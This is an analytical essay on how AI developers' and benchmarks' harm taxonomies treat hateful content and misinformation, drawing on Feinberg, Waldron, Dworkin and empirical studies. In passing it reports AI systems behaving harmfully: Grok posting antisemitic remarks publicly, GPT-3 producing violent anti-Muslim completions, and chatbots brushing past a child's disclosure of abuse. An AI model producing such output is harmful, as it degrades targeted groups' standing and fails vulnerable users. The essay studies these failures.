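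Drafters also put offense and injury under one heading. BeaverTails, a dataset that Ji and colleagues published in 2023 to help train safer models, has a single category for hate speech and offensive language. The MLCommons hate category is wider, with subcategories ranging from mass violence and genocide to making people feel unwelcome. The same taxonomy's violent crimes category excludes purely emotional harm, but its hate category includes distress caused by hostility to a protected group.

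This grouping is reasonable, because many people think that contempt for a group prepares others to attack it. But someone who doubts that link would have to split the category to accept the ban on encouraging genocide and reject the ban on unwelcoming remarks. The problem with headings is clearer in Google's filters for its Gemini models. Egal and Taskin record that the filters define hate speech as content that is rude, disrespectful or profane, and put attacks on a person's identity under harassment. Taken literally, this definition counts profanity as hate speech even when it isn't aimed at anyone.

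The third habit is to leave "harmful" undefined. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to the company's classifier, describes 13 categories of "harmful" content without defining the word. Its entries for harassment and hate also repeat the terms they are meant to explain. Harassment is content that promotes "harassing language towards any target", and hate is content that promotes hate based on traits such as race or religion. The entries are precise about the target, so hateful content about chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group.

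Even OpenAI's violence category covers more than injury, since it includes any depiction of death or violence. In the company's example, a frame from a war movie scores about 0.86 for violence. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and to avoid blocking content automatically. If developers follow that advice, the category labels the subject of a text or image, and someone still has to decide whether the content is harmful.

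Other lists publish no definitions. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories and found 30 too vague to classify. Of those, 26 consisted only of a name, such as "Toxic Language / Hate Speech", and all 26 came from two lists, Safe-Child-LLM and WildGuard.

Vidgen and colleagues give a more careful definition, under which a response demeans people if it ridicules, insults or condemns them because of a sensitive characteristic, such as religious affiliation. Like Simester and von Hirsch's test, this definition separates mockery of a religion's followers from mockery of its doctrine, but it makes no exception for a joke that someone requests and reads alone.

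Long lists of examples help people who test a model sort thousands of answers in the same way, which they would do badly with only the word "harm" to guide them. Abercrombie and colleagues made more than 1,000 judgments about 39 incidents, looked at where their annotators disagreed, and revised the definitions to increase agreement. This makes a list more consistent, but it does not show that everything on the list is a harm. People can agree about which jokes are rude, for example, and still disagree about whether a rude joke hurts anyone.

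### What the lists share and where they differ

The table compares five lists. AILuminate is the successor to the first MLCommons benchmark. The entries for AILuminate, Anthropic and Google come from Egal and Taskin's August 2026 record, and those for BeaverTails come from Vidgen and colleagues. The lists also differ in purpose. Anthropic's policy sets out what users may not do, OpenAI's and Google's lists are for filters, and AILuminate and BeaverTails are for testing and training.

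| Content | AILuminate v1.0 | BeaverTails | OpenAI's classifier | Anthropic's usage policy | Google's Gemini filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Violent crimes, weapons, self-harm | Violence, terrorism, self-harm | Violence, self-harm | Weapons, inciting violence | Dangerous content |
| Fraud | Part of nonviolent crimes | Part of financial crime | Part of advice on illicit acts | Named | Not named |
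| Hate | Named | Named, with offensive language | Named | Named, with violence | Named |
| Offensive language | Not named | Named, with hate | Only harassing language | Only emotionally harmful content | Part of hate speech |
| Misinformation | Only defamation | Named, for ethics, law and safety | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Controversial politics | Not named | Named | Not named | Only undermining democracy and targeted campaigning | Not named |

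Physical injury and hate appear in every column, while the last three rows differ from list to list. A larger comparison by Vidgen and colleagues has the same pattern. They matched the seven categories they had tests for against 17 other taxonomies and noted what else those taxonomies contained. All 17 had a counterpart for violent crime and 16 had one for hate. Only four had a separate entry for misinformation, and three had one for politics. The count for misinformation should probably be five, because the 17 include Klyman's study and the comparison omits its most common category, misinformation.

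Child sexual exploitation had a counterpart in 13 of the 17 systems, fewer than hate did, and that count includes Perspective's "toxicity", which is a loose match. Several of these systems began as filters for public comments, where insults are common, and their designers may have left child abuse to separate tools, so the difference is not evidence that anyone considers an insult worse than child abuse.

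The purpose of a list also seems to affect which disputed categories it includes. Ten of the 17 lists are safety filters, and six of those have an entry for insults, profanity or obscenity, but none has one for misinformation. The four taxonomies that list misinformation all come from research papers. This is probably because a filter can detect a swear word from the text alone, while detecting a false claim about vaccines requires outside information. WildGuard, an open moderation tool in Egal and Taskin's later audit, is an exception, with separate categories for false or misleading information and for material harm by misinformation.

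Company policies show the opposite pattern: misinformation or disinformation was one of the two most common prohibitions in Klyman's study. A company can forbid something in a contract without being able to detect it, and Klyman notes that publishing a policy costs a firm nothing if it does not invest in enforcement. AI21 Labs and Inflection prohibited misinformation altogether, but the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, prohibited only verifiable falsehoods spread to cause harm, which is much closer to Feinberg's idea of a wrongful setback.

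Nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying. Klyman classes all nine as startups. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such restriction. Only four of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited content that promotes eating disorders, although such content can contribute to serious illness.

Klyman notes that more policies name misinformation than name child sexual abuse material, and infers that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because all 30 policies forbid illegal content and so cover abuse material without naming it. Most false statements are legal, so a company that wants to forbid them has to say so. Klyman's explanation fits the restrictions on political campaigning better. Campaigning is legal and hurts nobody in the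 ordinary sense, but a developer whose chatbot wrote attack advertisements would face criticism.

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues compared 16 company policies with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sorted their contents into 314 risk categories. That is more than twice Klyman's 127, but it doesn't mean they found twice as many harms, because the count depends on how finely drafters divide each one. Fraud can be one category, or several if a drafter lists phishing, pyramid schemes and fake invoices separately.

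Frameworks for policymakers go further beyond injury and loss. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their own taxonomy with eight others from bodies such as the OECD, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Of the nine, eight included psychological harm and eight included political and economic harm, which covers the manipulation of political beliefs. Seven included physical harm and six included financial harm. Their own taxonomy has nine types and 69 specific harms, and was developed using a database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn largely from media, research and legal reports. The database ties the list to real events, but it probably also overrepresents harms that attract reporters, since a chatbot's offensive remark makes an easier story than a small billing fraud.

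Even long lists of harms can miss a plain injury. Egal and Taskin found that 104 of their 174 categories describe a model's output, while only 15 concern the user's condition or the effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that somebody is hurting her. They wrote five such conversations and tried them on six chatbots. In one, a child asking for help with science homework mentions that she was outside until one in the morning because her mother's boyfriend was "in a mood". Five chatbots offered a sentence or two of sympathy and confirmed that her paragraph had the right number of sentences, and the sixth mentioned only the homework.

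None of the 30 replies included the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test was small, and the two researchers scored the replies themselves. Still, being hit or shut out of the house is harm on Feinberg's account and everyone else's. A list that classifies forbidden text will miss it, because neither the child nor the chatbot has written anything forbidden.

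### Categories that left the lists

Lists of AI harms also lose categories. The first MLCommons taxonomy had a category for elections, which covered wrong information about when, where and how to vote. AILuminate v1.0 has 12 categories, none of them for elections. Wrong information about voting was one of the less contested forms of misinformation, because anyone can look up the date of an election and a voter who believes the wrong date can miss the chance to vote.

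In 2025 a large developer and several governments narrowed their lists of AI risks. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, which it describes as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Critics replied that the company would no longer test for mass manipulation before releasing a model. Their point has some force, because usage rules and investigations take effect only after a model is released. But persuasion is not wrong in itself, and a test of how often a model changes people's minds does not distinguish good arguments from deception.

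The British government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. "Bias" covers both a stereotype in a short story and a system that wrongly refuses people welfare payments. The refused payment sets back a welfare interest in Feinberg's sense, while the story usually does not. Drafters who add such a broad heading to a list of harms include offense as well as injury, and a government that removes the heading can exclude both.

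In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and ensure that the systems the government buys reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". Critics saw the request as political interference in a technical document. The framework is voluntary, so removing the references does not stop any company from restricting misinformation. The administration objected to one official view of which risks matter but supplied another, and a later administration can restore the references.

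The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An early draft also named large-scale discrimination, but the final version only requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. Civil society groups complained that this left the protection of rights largely to the companies' discretion. Because manipulation stayed on the list, OpenAI agreed by signing the code to assess a risk for European regulators that was closely related to the one it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

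## Hateful and offensive content

Hateful speech appears on nearly every list of AI harms, but it is harder to place in Feinberg's scheme than injury or fraud. A swastika on a placard plainly offends people, but it less obviously sets back anyone's interests.

Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, counts speech as hateful if it conveys that people deserve contempt because they belong to a social group, such as an ethnicity or a religion. Some such speech does obvious harm. Simpson imagines one person who shouts homophobic abuse into someone's ear and perforates the eardrum, and another who uses such abuse to threaten a colleague for months, causing intense distress. But a rule against assault or harassment would cover both cases. A separate rule against hateful content needs a reason that applies to the message itself. The usual reason is that hateful messages add to a cumulative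 harm, which Simpson compares to pollution. One car's exhaust may not make any identifiable person ill, but it adds to pollution that eventually makes people ill.

### Equal standing and the assurance of it

The best-known account of what hateful speech harms is Waldron's *Dignity and Defamation*, the 2009 Harvard lectures that became his book *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). By dignity he means a person's social status as an ordinary member of society whom others must treat as an equal. He wants the law to protect this status rather than people's feelings. Publishing the claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks the standing of Muslims, so he thinks a well-drafted law should forbid it. He would allow an attack on Muhammad or the Koran, even though it may distress Muslims just as much, because it attacks a belief. He admits that the distinction is delicate, because a victim feels the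 fear, shame and anger all at once.

People who are secure in their standing rarely think about it. A Muslim family can go for a walk without wondering whether the café will serve them, and the café doesn't need a sign saying that Muslims are welcome. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance", a term he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. He compares it to street lighting because it benefits everyone, but it depends on millions of people not undermining it rather than on a utility company. If posters appear calling for Muslims to be deported, the father has to consider who put them up and whether the walk is still a good idea. Even if the police keep the family safe, they have lost that assurance.

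Waldron also thinks the posters help bigots find each other. Frank Collin, who led the Nazis at Skokie, said he wanted fierce anti-Semites "to come out of the woodwork". Critics often complain that hate speech laws drive hatred underground. Waldron replies that this is the laws' purpose, because isolated bigots find it harder to act together.

He describes the harm as the loss of assurance itself, and does not try to prove that such laws reduce violence or discrimination. The harm comes mainly from what people print, post or display, which lasts longer than a spoken insult. In Feinberg's terms, secure standing looks like a welfare interest, and if people also have a right to it, someone who undermines it harms them.

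### Speech that ranks people

The philosopher Rae Langton argues that some speech subordinates people directly, whatever happens afterwards. She relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between what a person brings about by speaking and what he does in speaking. An employer who tells a worker "You're fired" dismisses him in saying it, and the worker may weep as an effect. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply Langton's argument to a sign reading "Whites only". The sign has the effect of keeping black customers away, but it also forbids them to enter, ranks them as inferior and makes discrimination against them legitimate.

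The sign can do this because the owner controls the door. In *Rae Langton*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Langton makes a similar point about the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, which ranked Jews as vermin with what seemed to be the government's backing. A drunk who shouts the same words has no such authority, but *The authority of hate speech* proposes that a speaker can acquire authority informally when hearers and bystanders go along with him. Suppose a man on a train tells a woman in a headscarf that she has no right to a seat, and the other passengers look at their phones. Their silence may give his words some authority in that carriage.

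It is harder to believe that the man has changed the woman's position in society. Simpson, criticizing a related argument by the philosopher Andrew Altman, points out that treating someone as an inferior is different from making her one. The man has treated the woman as an inferior, but she still has her job and her vote.

AI researchers use a broader concept, representational harm, which covers depicting a social group as inferior, stereotyping it or leaving it out. They contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system denies someone a job or a loan. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to continue a sentence that began with two Muslims walking into a place. Of 100 continuations, 66 involved violence, far more than when the sentence was about Christians, although the researchers had not asked for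 anything hostile.

Such a pattern is a good reason to fix a model, since it makes the output inaccurate as well as insulting, but researchers have often skipped the question of whether it harms anyone. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many did not explain why the behavior they measured was harmful, or to whom. The most promising explanation of the harm, which is close to Waldron's, is that a stereotype repeated in millions of answers could gradually lower a group's standing, even though no single story does.

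### Objections from liberty, legitimacy and causation

Edwin Baker, an American scholar of free speech, objected to hate speech laws on grounds of autonomy. As Waldron reports his view, the law may stop a person from acting on her values but must let her express them, so that she can present herself to others as who she is. On this view, the law may forbid a racist employer to turn away black applicants but must let him say that he would like to. Waldron answers that this assumes words cannot do the kind of damage actions do. If they can, autonomy gives no special reason to protect them. That seems right, but Waldron still has to show that hate speech does such damage.

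Ronald Dworkin objected to hate speech bans on democratic grounds. He argued that a majority may enforce an antidiscrimination law against people who hate it only if those people had a fair chance to oppose it in their own terms. If the state bans their leaflets, it weakens its claim to their obedience. Waldron asks whether a British landlord may then turn away South Asian tenants, since Britain bans some racist publications. Dworkin told him that Britain was on balance entitled to enforce its discrimination laws, but with a "deficit in legitimacy".

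Waldron tries to show that the deficit can be very small. A person may oppose an antidiscrimination law by:

- rejecting the principle that government owes everyone equal concern;
- expounding a theory that some races are inferior;
- calling the people whom the law protects no better than animals;
- comparing them, in a leaflet or on the radio, to rats or cockroaches.

He says most hate speech laws target the bottom of this list and leave the opponent a civil way to make roughly the same point. He adds that basic racial equality is no longer an open question, so silencing its most vicious opponents does little harm to democracy. He contrasts this with the case of Hugh Owens, who advertised a bumper sticker with a Christian message against homosexuality in a Saskatoon newspaper in 1997. A board of inquiry ordered Owens and the newspaper to pay the complainants $1,500, but an appeal court reversed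 the decision, partly because Canadians were still debating gay rights.

In *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, Dworkin doubts that racial questions are settled, and thinks they look less settled in several Western countries than they did decades ago. He also points out that politicians who want votes are less likely to compare people to cockroaches than to say that all Muslims are terrorists or that immigrants should go back where they came from. Neither of these last two statements denies that anyone is human. This is a problem for Waldron, who wants the law to cover the claim about terrorists, because the more ordinary political speech a law covers, the harder it is to argue that the law does minimal harm to democracy.

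The two also disagree about what citizens owe each other. Dworkin holds that a government must treat everyone's fate as equally important, but that individuals need not. He was an atheist and was deeply offended by the popular view that atheists cannot be trusted because their morals have no foundation. But he wrote, "I must accept the right of others to hold me in contempt."

Waldron allows people to despise bankers or presidents for what they have done, but not to deny anyone's basic status as a person with rights. He also thinks governments cannot secure this status alone. In 1957 soldiers had to help desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and no state could provide an armed escort for everyone who needed one. Equality under the law therefore depends on most citizens respecting it voluntarily. This gives the state a reason to care what citizens publicly say about each other, but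 does not show that it may punish them for saying it.

Simpson accepts much of Waldron's description but thinks he blames hate speech for a threat that comes from the contempt behind it. A woman whose neighbors despise her may, by luck, never have noticed. She loses her assurance when one of them puts up a poster, but the threat was already there. Banning the poster would leave the contempt in place, and she could still discover it through hints or by reading about someone's prosecution. Simpson wants evidence for any claim that bans make people less bigoted over time. Waldron's point about coordination is the best reply, because a poster that brings isolated bigots together adds a danger to the existing contempt. But this is also a causal claim that needs evidence.

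Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, worries most about enforcement. In *HATE* (2018) she argues that hate speech laws are unavoidably vague, and that officials tend to use them against minorities and dissenters. She had earlier cited a speech code at the University of Michigan, under which white people accused black people of racist speech in more than twenty cases. She prefers counterspeech, which means answering hateful speech instead of banning it. Lepoutre, in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, grants that hate speech assaults dignity but reaches a similar conclusion, because he thinks counterspeech is better at blocking that harm. A defender of bans can reply that answering a hateful poster does not remove it, and that the people it targets should not have to keep arguing for their own equality.

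### Evidence on effects

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz provide some of the best evidence that online hostility contributes to violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), they studied 3,335 attacks on refugees in Germany between early 2015 and early 2017. They measured hostility by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in towns where Facebook was popular than in similar towns where it was not.

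That pattern alone could mean that heavy Facebook users were already more prejudiced. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages, during which the link largely disappeared. An outage does not make anybody less prejudiced, so something about being online seems to have turned existing prejudice into attacks, which matters for Simpson's objection.

The study does not isolate hate speech, however. Some posts about refugees are not hateful, and an outage also stops people from reading the news and organizing with friends. If ordinary political posts caused the effect, a ban on slurs could leave most of it in place.

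*Exposure to Hate Speech Increases Prejudice Through Desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two representative Polish surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people. Respondents who encountered hate speech more often tended to find it less disturbing and to be more prejudiced against its targets. Surveys cannot show which came first, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 76 people. Participants repeatedly exposed to hateful comments became less sensitive to them and more prejudiced than a control group. The experiment was small and doesn't show how long the change lasts.

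Neither study measured Waldron's assurance, which would require asking members of targeted groups how secure they feel before and after hateful material appears. Some evidence also supports counterspeech. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) tested replies to 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy led users to delete more of their old messages and post fewer new ones, but only by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Humor and warnings had no consistent effect.

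There is reasonable evidence that public hostility can contribute to violence and prejudice, but much less evidence about what a rule against hateful wording would prevent.

### When a chatbot writes for one person

Most of this argument and evidence concerns speech that many people can see. If a man asks a chatbot for a racist rant and reads it alone, his neighbors don't see it and keep their assurance, and other racists learn nothing about him. Waldron's argument barely applies here, and he says explicitly that he does not want to control people's thoughts.

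It applies fully when a chatbot's output is public. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Anyone could read those posts, so they were part of the visible environment, like a poster on a wall.

Langton's argument depends on authority, and how much authority a model's words carry depends heavily on what the user asked for. If he requests a speech for a villain in a play, he has no reason to take it as the model's considered judgment. If he asks an ordinary question about history and the model tells him that one people is less intelligent than another, he may believe it because he uses the same model to check his homework or his taxes. An unrequested stereotype in a calm answer could therefore do more damage than a requested rant full of slurs. Rules based on hateful wording will tend to catch the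 rant but miss the stereotype.

Desensitization could also happen in private, since a user who generates hateful text every evening is exposing himself to it. But he chose to do so, and if it affects only his own character, a ban is paternalistic. Desensitization harms others if it leads him to treat them worse.

The strongest argument for refusing the private request is that the user may publish the text. A chatbot can write five hundred different posts in the time he takes to write one, so it could make a small group of bigots look large, which would damage assurance in the way Waldron fears. This argument is much stronger for a request for five hundred posts than for a single paragraph, which the user could easily write himself.

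### What the wording of the rules leaves open

OpenAI has strengthened its rule on hate. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed "discourage hate" among the model's default behaviors, next to kindness and fairness. By February 2025 OpenAI had a separate rule, which the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives as "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of that version, also said that no idea was "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model did not cause significant harm. The two commitments are compatible if the model may explain a racist theory but not write propaganda for it, although somebody still has to decide when an explanation becomes propaganda.

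Companies also choose which groups to protect. OpenAI's moderation guide names race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* collected other companies' policies in January 2024, and their coverage differed. Cohere included age and disease, and Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi, included immigration status. Anthropic ended its list with "any other identifying trait", which could cover almost any group. Google prohibited content that "promotes or encourages hatred" without limiting that rule to particular groups.

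OpenAI's list names traits rather than vulnerable groups, so contempt for white people or men counts as hate just as contempt for black people or women does. The rule is easy to state and looks fair. But Waldron's argument is about minorities whose equal standing is recent and fragile, so it gives much weaker support for protecting a group that has long been secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* treats it as an open question whether dominant groups can be targets of hate speech at all. A company can defend the rule on grounds of equal treatment, but that is a different value from preventing harm.

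Several of the 2024 policies also mixed harm with offense. Cohere's terms banned "offensive" and "vulgar" material. AI21 listed hate speech among illegal activities, although most of it is legal in the United States.

The central words in definitions of hateful content also need interpretation. The MLCommons category covers responses that "demean" people because of a sensitive characteristic, while other drafters prefer "derogatory" or "hateful". Readers will disagree about whether an unflattering sentence is also contemptuous.

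Quotation causes a different problem, because a history teacher who wants a summary of Nazi propaganda needs the model to repeat some of it. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for this by considering the purpose of the text. A classifier has less information, and OpenAI's guide warns that it can flag even a refusal that discusses harmful content. Satire is harder still, because a novelist may want a bigot's monologue that makes readers despise the bigot, and a better monologue will more closely resemble a real bigot's speech.

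The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking. When a gay man uses an old insult for himself and his friends, he is not denying their equal standing. Inflection's rule for Pi forbade "any slurs", which is simple to apply but would stop Pi from helping him with a comedy routine that uses the word. An exception for him would have to rely on what users say about themselves, and a bigot could lie to qualify for it.

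### One forum, three posts

Suppose a user asks for a neighborhood forum post about immigrants from a nearby country. In one version, he wants it to call Anna, a neighbor from that country, a lazy liar. In another, he wants it to say that people from her country are by nature less intelligent than everyone else. In the third, he wants it to say that they commit theft at twice the rate of native citizens, a figure that researchers dispute.

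The table gives the most likely result under each rule. The Google column uses the policy of January 2024.

| Post | OpenAI's classifier | OpenAI's Model Spec | MLCommons hate category | Google | Value that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is a lazy liar | Harassment | Falls under the rule on abuse, not the rule on hate | Not covered unless the insult concerns her origin | Covered as bullying or insult | A private person's peace against the freedom to be rude |
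| Her people are less intelligent by nature | Hate | Forbidden | Covered as demeaning | Probably covered as promoting hatred | Equal standing against the freedom to deny it |
| They steal at twice the native rate | Depends on the wording | Open to discussion, but not as hateful propaganda | Depends on whether the claim demeans them | Unclear, because it may have "unfair or adverse impacts" | Open inquiry against the group's reputation |

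The insult to Anna has the most obvious victim of the three, but it is the least likely to raise a question about hate. If the user adds her nationality to the insult, OpenAI's classifier may move it from harassment to hate. The second version may not upset Anna any more than the first, but it gives her compatriots a reason to feel targeted too. Waldron cares about this distinction, and a rule that treats the second insult as worse reflects something like his view. Someone who thinks only individuals can suffer harm would look at what each insult does to Anna. If the insult is a single post on a forum she can leave, they might call either version offense under Feinberg's balancing test.

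Nearly all the rules block the claim about intelligence, even when the user writes it politely and without slurs. The companies may go further than the laws Waldron defends, which he thinks might restrict only some racial theories, depending on how hatefully people express them. Dworkin would let the user publish the claim, because he thinks a just government cannot require citizens to respect one another. That principle applies to governments, so a company can refuse without violating it. But it would then be refusing because it rejects the claim and does not want to help spread it. Most people would agree with the company, but it would still be making a judgment about equality rather than a neutral finding that somebody will get hurt.

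The claim about theft is the most difficult, partly because it resembles material that courts have treated as group defamation. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the US Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for a leaflet that attributed rape, robbery and other crimes to black people in general. A crime rate is a weaker claim, since it doesn't imply that any particular immigrant is a thief, but readers may still treat Anna as a suspect. A ban on discussing such figures would stop people from finding out whether the police treat immigrants unfairly, or whether the immigrants are younger than the native population, which by itself tends to raise a crime rate.

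The framing of a request often affects a chatbot's answer. The Future of Free Speech asked AI21's chatbot why some people consider crime among black Americans more concerning than crime by white people against them, and why some want transgender athletes kept out of women's tournaments. The chatbot gave the arguments both times, with caveats. A request to report what others argue is easier to grant than a request to make the argument, even when a reader would learn the same things from either.

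If the theft figure is accurate and the post explains how researchers arrived at it, the post doesn't seem to wrong anyone. If the user made the figure up, he is spreading a falsehood that could lose Anna a job. If the figure is accurate but he leaves out the age difference because it would spoil his point, the post misleads even though every word may be true. No definition of hate can separate these cases, because they differ in whether the figure is accurate and whether the user left out the age difference.

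## Misinformation and the question of who judges truth

Companies write rules against misinformation partly to deal with claims like the theft figure in the forum post. Some falsehoods are easy to classify because people condemned them as harmful long before there was a general word for false content.

### Falsehoods with a victim

A fraudster bills a business for work nobody did, and the business pays. A man posts a lie that Anna was convicted of burglary, and she loses her cleaning job. A website tells diabetics that cinnamon can replace insulin, and a reader who believes it ends up in hospital. These falsehoods set back people's interests in money, livelihood and health. The fraudster and the man who lied about Anna also wronged their victims, and so did the website's owner if he knew the claim was false or never bothered to check. All three cases are harm in Feinberg's sense, and a company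 can forbid them under rules on fraud, defamation and dangerous medical advice, without any rule on misinformation.

The wider category includes false statements whose victims are harder to identify. A woman who wrongly believes that the moon landings were staged is no poorer or sicker for it. A false story about a minister's tax plans may change some votes, though no voter can show how it harmed him. People who want to restrict such statements usually point to their cumulative effect, as they do with hateful speech. Thousands of small falsehoods might leave voters unable to judge their government, or make them distrust accurate reports.

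False claims also differ from poison in that they do damage only if somebody believes and acts on them. Mill and Feinberg would let a competent adult take risks with his own health, but that argument is weak when someone has lied to him about the risk, because he has not really chosen it. His decision may also hurt people who never saw the claim, such as a baby too young for a measles vaccine.

### What a definition has to settle

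A definition of misinformation has to settle whether misleading truths count, whether intent matters, and who certifies the facts. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and colleagues, 2023) asked 150 academic experts how they understood the term. The most popular definition covered misleading as well as false information, but the experts disagreed about how much intent matters and what kinds of content qualify. Researchers' usage may not suit a company's policy, where an overly broad definition does more than make data less useful. It leads a model to refuse to help people write things they are entitled to write.

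A definition limited to false statements would be easier to apply, but it would not cover the theft figure that leaves out the immigrants' age. Including misleading statements would cover that figure, along with a great deal of ordinary persuasion, since lawyers, charities and advertisers all choose the facts that help them. Somebody would have to decide what a fair account would have included. Statements can also be false without misleading anyone much. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact and judged 18 of the claims only narrowly inaccurate. An example would be a post that says a bridge cost £90 million when it cost £88 million.

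Two similar recent definitions of misinformation treat the speaker's intent differently. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues define misinformation as false or misleading information that its creators and sharers do not know to be false, and disinformation as the kind they do know to be false. They put scams, hoaxes and clickbait in a separate group because people make those for money or amusement. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, instead distinguish misinformation from disinformation by whether the speaker means harm. If a man makes up a story about a shark in the local river to amuse his friends, he knows it is false but means no harm, so the story is a hoax under the first definition and probably misinformation under the second.

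Abbas and colleagues add a third term, mal-information, for genuine information used to cause personal harm through prejudice, hate speech or harassment. Publishing a woman's home address so that strangers will threaten her would qualify. Their scheme has no obvious place for a true but misleading post about a vaccine. Their definition of misinformation includes misleading content, but their chart classifies information as either true or false, and the post does not attack any particular person.

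Intent is useful for deciding whom to blame but less useful for preventing damage. A diabetic who gives up insulin on a website's advice becomes just as ill if the site's owner was sincere. Intent is harder to use with chatbots, since a model can invent a court case when nobody involved meant to deceive. Anyone applying a rule based on intent then has to consider the user, who may have believed the answer, or the developer, who may have tried to prevent it.

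Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues count information as false or misleading when the best evidence publicly available at the time shows it to be so. This standard is sensible, but someone still has to assess the evidence, and official bodies and companies have both done it badly. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public it was a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne, a claim it later had to revise. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that people had made the virus, treating an open question as settled. It dropped the rule in May, though this did not show that the virus came from a laboratory.

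Many governments have nevertheless given officials the job of judging what is true. Abbas and colleagues coded 409 laws and policies on false or misleading online content, and found that what they call truth-policing was still among the most common approaches. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down such measures. Lawmakers increasingly write rules about specific harms, such as deepfakes, election interference and intimate images shared without consent. Regulation has still grown, with countries adopting 11 such instruments in 2016 and 71 in 2025. But under the narrower rules, a court can decide whether a video fakes a woman's body without deciding what is true about vaccines or the economy.

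### True stories about a vaccine

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024) suggests how much a rule limited to false statements would miss. Allen, Watts and Rand examined how far misinformation explained Americans' reluctance to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They ran experiments with 18,725 people, some of whom saw vaccine stories before saying whether they intended to get the vaccine. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each predicted effect by the number of times people had seen the link.

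Vaccine stories that fact-checkers flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged stories, but they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged misinformation lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged stories that encouraged doubt lowered it by about 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. One of the most viewed unflagged stories was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Nearly 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all the flagged stories together.

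These figures are only estimates. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and Allen and colleagues had to assume that the effects would carry over from an experiment to Facebook and add up across many stories. Some unflagged stories are also false, because fact-checkers miss things. But the estimates would have to badly understate the effect of flagged stories to account for a 46-fold gap.

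The request for a social media post that uses only true facts to suggest that a vaccine is dangerous resembles the *Tribune* story. Suppose the user wants the post to say that 100 people died within two weeks of getting the vaccine. The number is accurate, but a million people got the vaccine. About one in 10,000 people of their age dies in any two-week period, so about 100 of them would have died without it. Everything in the post would be true, but many readers would wrongly take it as evidence that the vaccine is dangerous.

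A reader who skips the vaccine and becomes seriously ill has suffered a setback to his health, but whether the writer wronged him depends on what the writer knew. If the writer knew how many people die in an ordinary fortnight and left that figure out to frighten people, he deceived his readers as surely as if he had lied. If he had never thought about that figure, he made a mistake that professional journalists also make.

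A rule against true but discouraging stories would also harm people. In April 2021, US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because of rare but serious blood clots. Early reports of the clots discouraged people from getting vaccinated, but they also allowed regulators to respond to a real danger. The reports looked much like the doctor's story, and at first nobody could be sure which of the two would matter.

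The model can add the missing comparison to the user's post by writing that 100 people died within two weeks, that about 100 would have been expected to die anyway, and that the figure alone does not show a danger. This would no longer be the post the user asked for, so the model should tell him about the change. A developer who prefers this answer puts the readers' interest in an accurate picture above the user's freedom to argue one-sidedly. Many people would agree with that choice, though newspapers publish one-sided opinion pieces every day.

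### How company rules treat the vaccine post

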